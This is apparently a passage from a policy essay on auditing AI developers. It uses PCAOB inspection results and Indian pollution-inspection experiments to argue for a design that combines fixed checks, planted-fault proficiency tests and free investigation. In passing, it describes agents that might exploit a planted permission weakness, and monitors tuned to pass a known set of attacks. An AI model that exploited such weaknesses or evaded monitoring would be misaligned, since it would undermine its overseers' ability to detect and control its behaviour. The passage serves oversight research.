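Some evidence suggests that PCAOB inspections improve audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors who faced inspection with those in countries that did not let inspectors in. The auditors who faced inspection were more willing to report that a client might fail or had weak financial controls.

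The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and the latest comes from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a deficiency |
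|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In 2025, PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in about 20 of 256 Big Four audits, compared with about 50 of 255 the year before. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of a fall this large by chance at one in 14,000. Either the audits improved or the inspections changed. EY, whose deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

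A commentary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog is sceptical of the four reports and suggests that the PCAOB may have removed findings at the audit firms' request, though it concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process. Firms can challenge a draft report before publication, and the four reports were dated across nine weeks, whereas the previous year's four had all carried the same date. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff.

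The 2025 rate is less surprising given that the rate in 2020 was 12%. Two smaller firms also improved, BDO from 60% to 34% and Grant Thornton from 48% to 33%. This could mean better audits across the industry or more lenient inspectors, and the figures aren't enough to tell which. The PCAOB could find out by having its current inspectors re-examine a random selection of the 2024 files without seeing the earlier results. If they found far fewer deficiencies in the same files, that would show that inspectors had become more lenient. An overseer of AI auditors should plan such repeats from the start, because its results will also depend on who does the assessing.

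The PCAOB is in a weaker position than it was. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it, but the Senate removed the provision. Its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' systems of quality control (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). The PCAOB standard for those systems takes effect on 15 December 2026. In November the board also divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

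Overseers of AI evaluators should review the files from individual assessments, not just the evaluators' written procedures. Those procedures might require two people to read every suspicious transcript, but an overseer would have to open the file to learn that both had misunderstood it. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body examine a random sample of assessments, the most consequential ones, and any that attract credible complaints. An evaluator would have to redo unsupported work at its own expense and could receive no new assignments after serious or repeated failures.

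### What AI evaluators have so far

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard can reduce disagreements caused by one team having more time with a model than another, but two teams could follow it exactly and still rate the same fault differently. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the standard also bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. SecureBio has published principles that expand on the standard.

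Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would tell readers how much confidence an audit can support:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly draws conclusions about a particular system.
- Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider view of its risks.
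- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* recommends level 1 audits for frontier AI generally and, soon, level 2 audits for the most advanced developers. According to the paper, a level 2 audit would reveal negligence, selective reporting of results, and differences between a company's policies and its behaviour.

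The levels would show how much access the auditor had, so readers would not assume that a clean report based on the company's own summaries contradicts a critical report based on its logs. They would not measure how serious the findings are.

California has begun to decide who may call themselves an auditor. Kalkar and colleagues report that SB 813 and AB 1405 became law in September 2026. Organisations seeking recognition under SB 813 must demonstrate their expertise, independence and documented methods, and AB 1405 gives AI auditors until 2029 to register. Registration would give the state a list of people and organisations to test, although it will not by itself make auditors agree.

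Charnock and colleagues suggest contract templates, mainly so that developers and evaluators do not have to draft each agreement from scratch. Shared terms would also make it easier to compare the findings of evaluators such as Apollo and Transluce, which now work under different terms.

### Tests with planted faults

Proficiency tests directly measure how well auditors detect faults, because whoever sets the test knows how many faults there are. Kalkar and colleagues take the idea from forensic laboratories, where analysts receive samples with known answers. They suggest hiding tests in routine work where possible, since people may be more careful when they know someone is testing them.

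Anthropic's exercise with a planted objective showed that researchers can build such a test for a model. To test a resident auditor, an outside body could add invented transcripts of agent misconduct to the records the auditor reads, or loosen a permission in a copy of the developer's systems. Planting a fault in the live system would be dangerous, because an agent might exploit it before the auditor found it. A few people at the host would have to know about the test and not warn the auditor.

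A short test gives only a rough estimate of an auditor's detection rate. An auditor who finds 16 of 20 planted faults has a detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Twenty faults are enough to identify a very poor auditor, but separating good auditors from slightly better ones would take many more. The test also covers only faults that somebody has thought of, so a team that does well may still miss an unfamiliar kind.

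### AI agents as audit assistants

AI agents could remove some causes of disagreement between people. An agent can apply the same instructions to every transcript without tiring. Its answers may vary between runs, but an auditor can easily repeat the analysis. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, partly so that different audits apply them consistently.

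Every copy of a model may make the same mistake, whichever evaluator is using it. In the averaging formula, r between two copies may be close to 1 for errors that come from the model's training, so running the model ten times would remove little of that error. METR's investigators found this kind of systematic error at OpenAI, where GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries often reflected the point of view of the agent under investigation.

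Switching to another company's model may help less than expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The study used test questions rather than transcripts, and newer models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to count two AI readers as independent.

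Human auditors can look for shared errors by reading some of the transcripts the agents cleared. Suppose the agents clear 100,000 transcripts, and a person reads 300 at random and finds nothing wrong. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of cleared transcripts with a problem, so up to 1,000 could still have one. Planted transcripts would also help by showing which kinds of misconduct the agents miss.

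### When uniformity makes audits worse

Uniform checks are easy to game because they are predictable. If every auditor tries the same 50 attacks on a monitor, engineers will make sure it catches those 50, and the auditors' results will be consistent but uninformative. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation could become a set of streamlined checklists without scientific rigour or context.

Checklists help with known faults, as the handheld device for Florida's restaurant inspectors showed, but they are much less useful for unexpected ones. No standard list would have included the obscure setting that METR's employee found at Anthropic by looking for weaknesses.

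*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes a second experiment in Gujarat, which tested what happens when inspectors lose some of this freedom. The state regulator's inspectors normally decided which industrial plants to visit. The researchers randomly chose a group of plants to receive about twice as many inspections, and assigned the extra visits at random.

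The extra inspections improved compliance only slightly and found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator had chosen. The researchers then modeled how the regulator picked its targets. They estimated that half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In the model, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

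The threefold figure comes from simulations, so it is less certain than the experimental result. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Even with poor information, the inspectors' judgement was quite valuable.

The 2018 finding is consistent with the 2013 trial, in which stricter rules made private auditors more honest. Those rules governed who chose the auditor and how others checked the readings, while the discretion in the 2018 study concerned where to look. Together, the two studies support strict rules for measuring and reporting a fault, and freedom in choosing where to search for one.

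AI auditors may gain less from this freedom to choose what to check at first, because Gujarat's inspectors had years of experience with the same industries. A resident who has come to trust the host may also choose badly, so some random checks are still necessary, particularly in areas the resident considers safe.

### A fixed minimum and free time

A workable design would require the same basic checks at every developer and leave more than half of the residents' time unassigned. Each week, the residents would draw random samples of agent records and monitor alerts, and compare agents' permissions with those the developer had approved. They would also repeat old attacks to see whether earlier repairs still worked. All teams would record the results in the same form. In their unassigned time, residents could investigate any suspicion within their access rights without asking permission. An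 outside reader would rate every finding separately.

The table estimates the work at one developer with six residents, each working 220 days a year. The quantities are assumptions chosen to show the scale.

| Work | Who does it | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks, two days in five | Residents | 528 |
| Calibration, one day a month each | Residents | 72 |
| Free investigation | Residents | 720 |
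| Second readings of 60 findings, two days each | Outside reviewers | 120 |
| Back-checks on a tenth of the fixed checks | Outside reviewers | 53 |
| Two tests with planted faults, 30 days each | Outside reviewers | 60 |
| Panels of three for 12 serious findings, one day each | Outside reviewers | 36 |

The outside work takes 269 days, or about 1.2 people per developer. Five developers would need 30 residents and six outside reviewers. If postings lasted 18 months, 20 residents would leave each year, and training each replacement for six months would keep ten people in training at any time. Four more people would inspect the evaluators, bringing the total to 50.

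That is slightly more than METR's full-time staff. Employing that many people would cost little relative to the budgets of the companies involved, but they would be a large share of the people who can do this work today.

Smaller teams would also have to reduce the fixed checks. If a developer hosted only three residents, the same checks would take 528 of their combined 660 days. After calibration, they would have 96 days left, less than 15% of their time, to look for anything not on the list.
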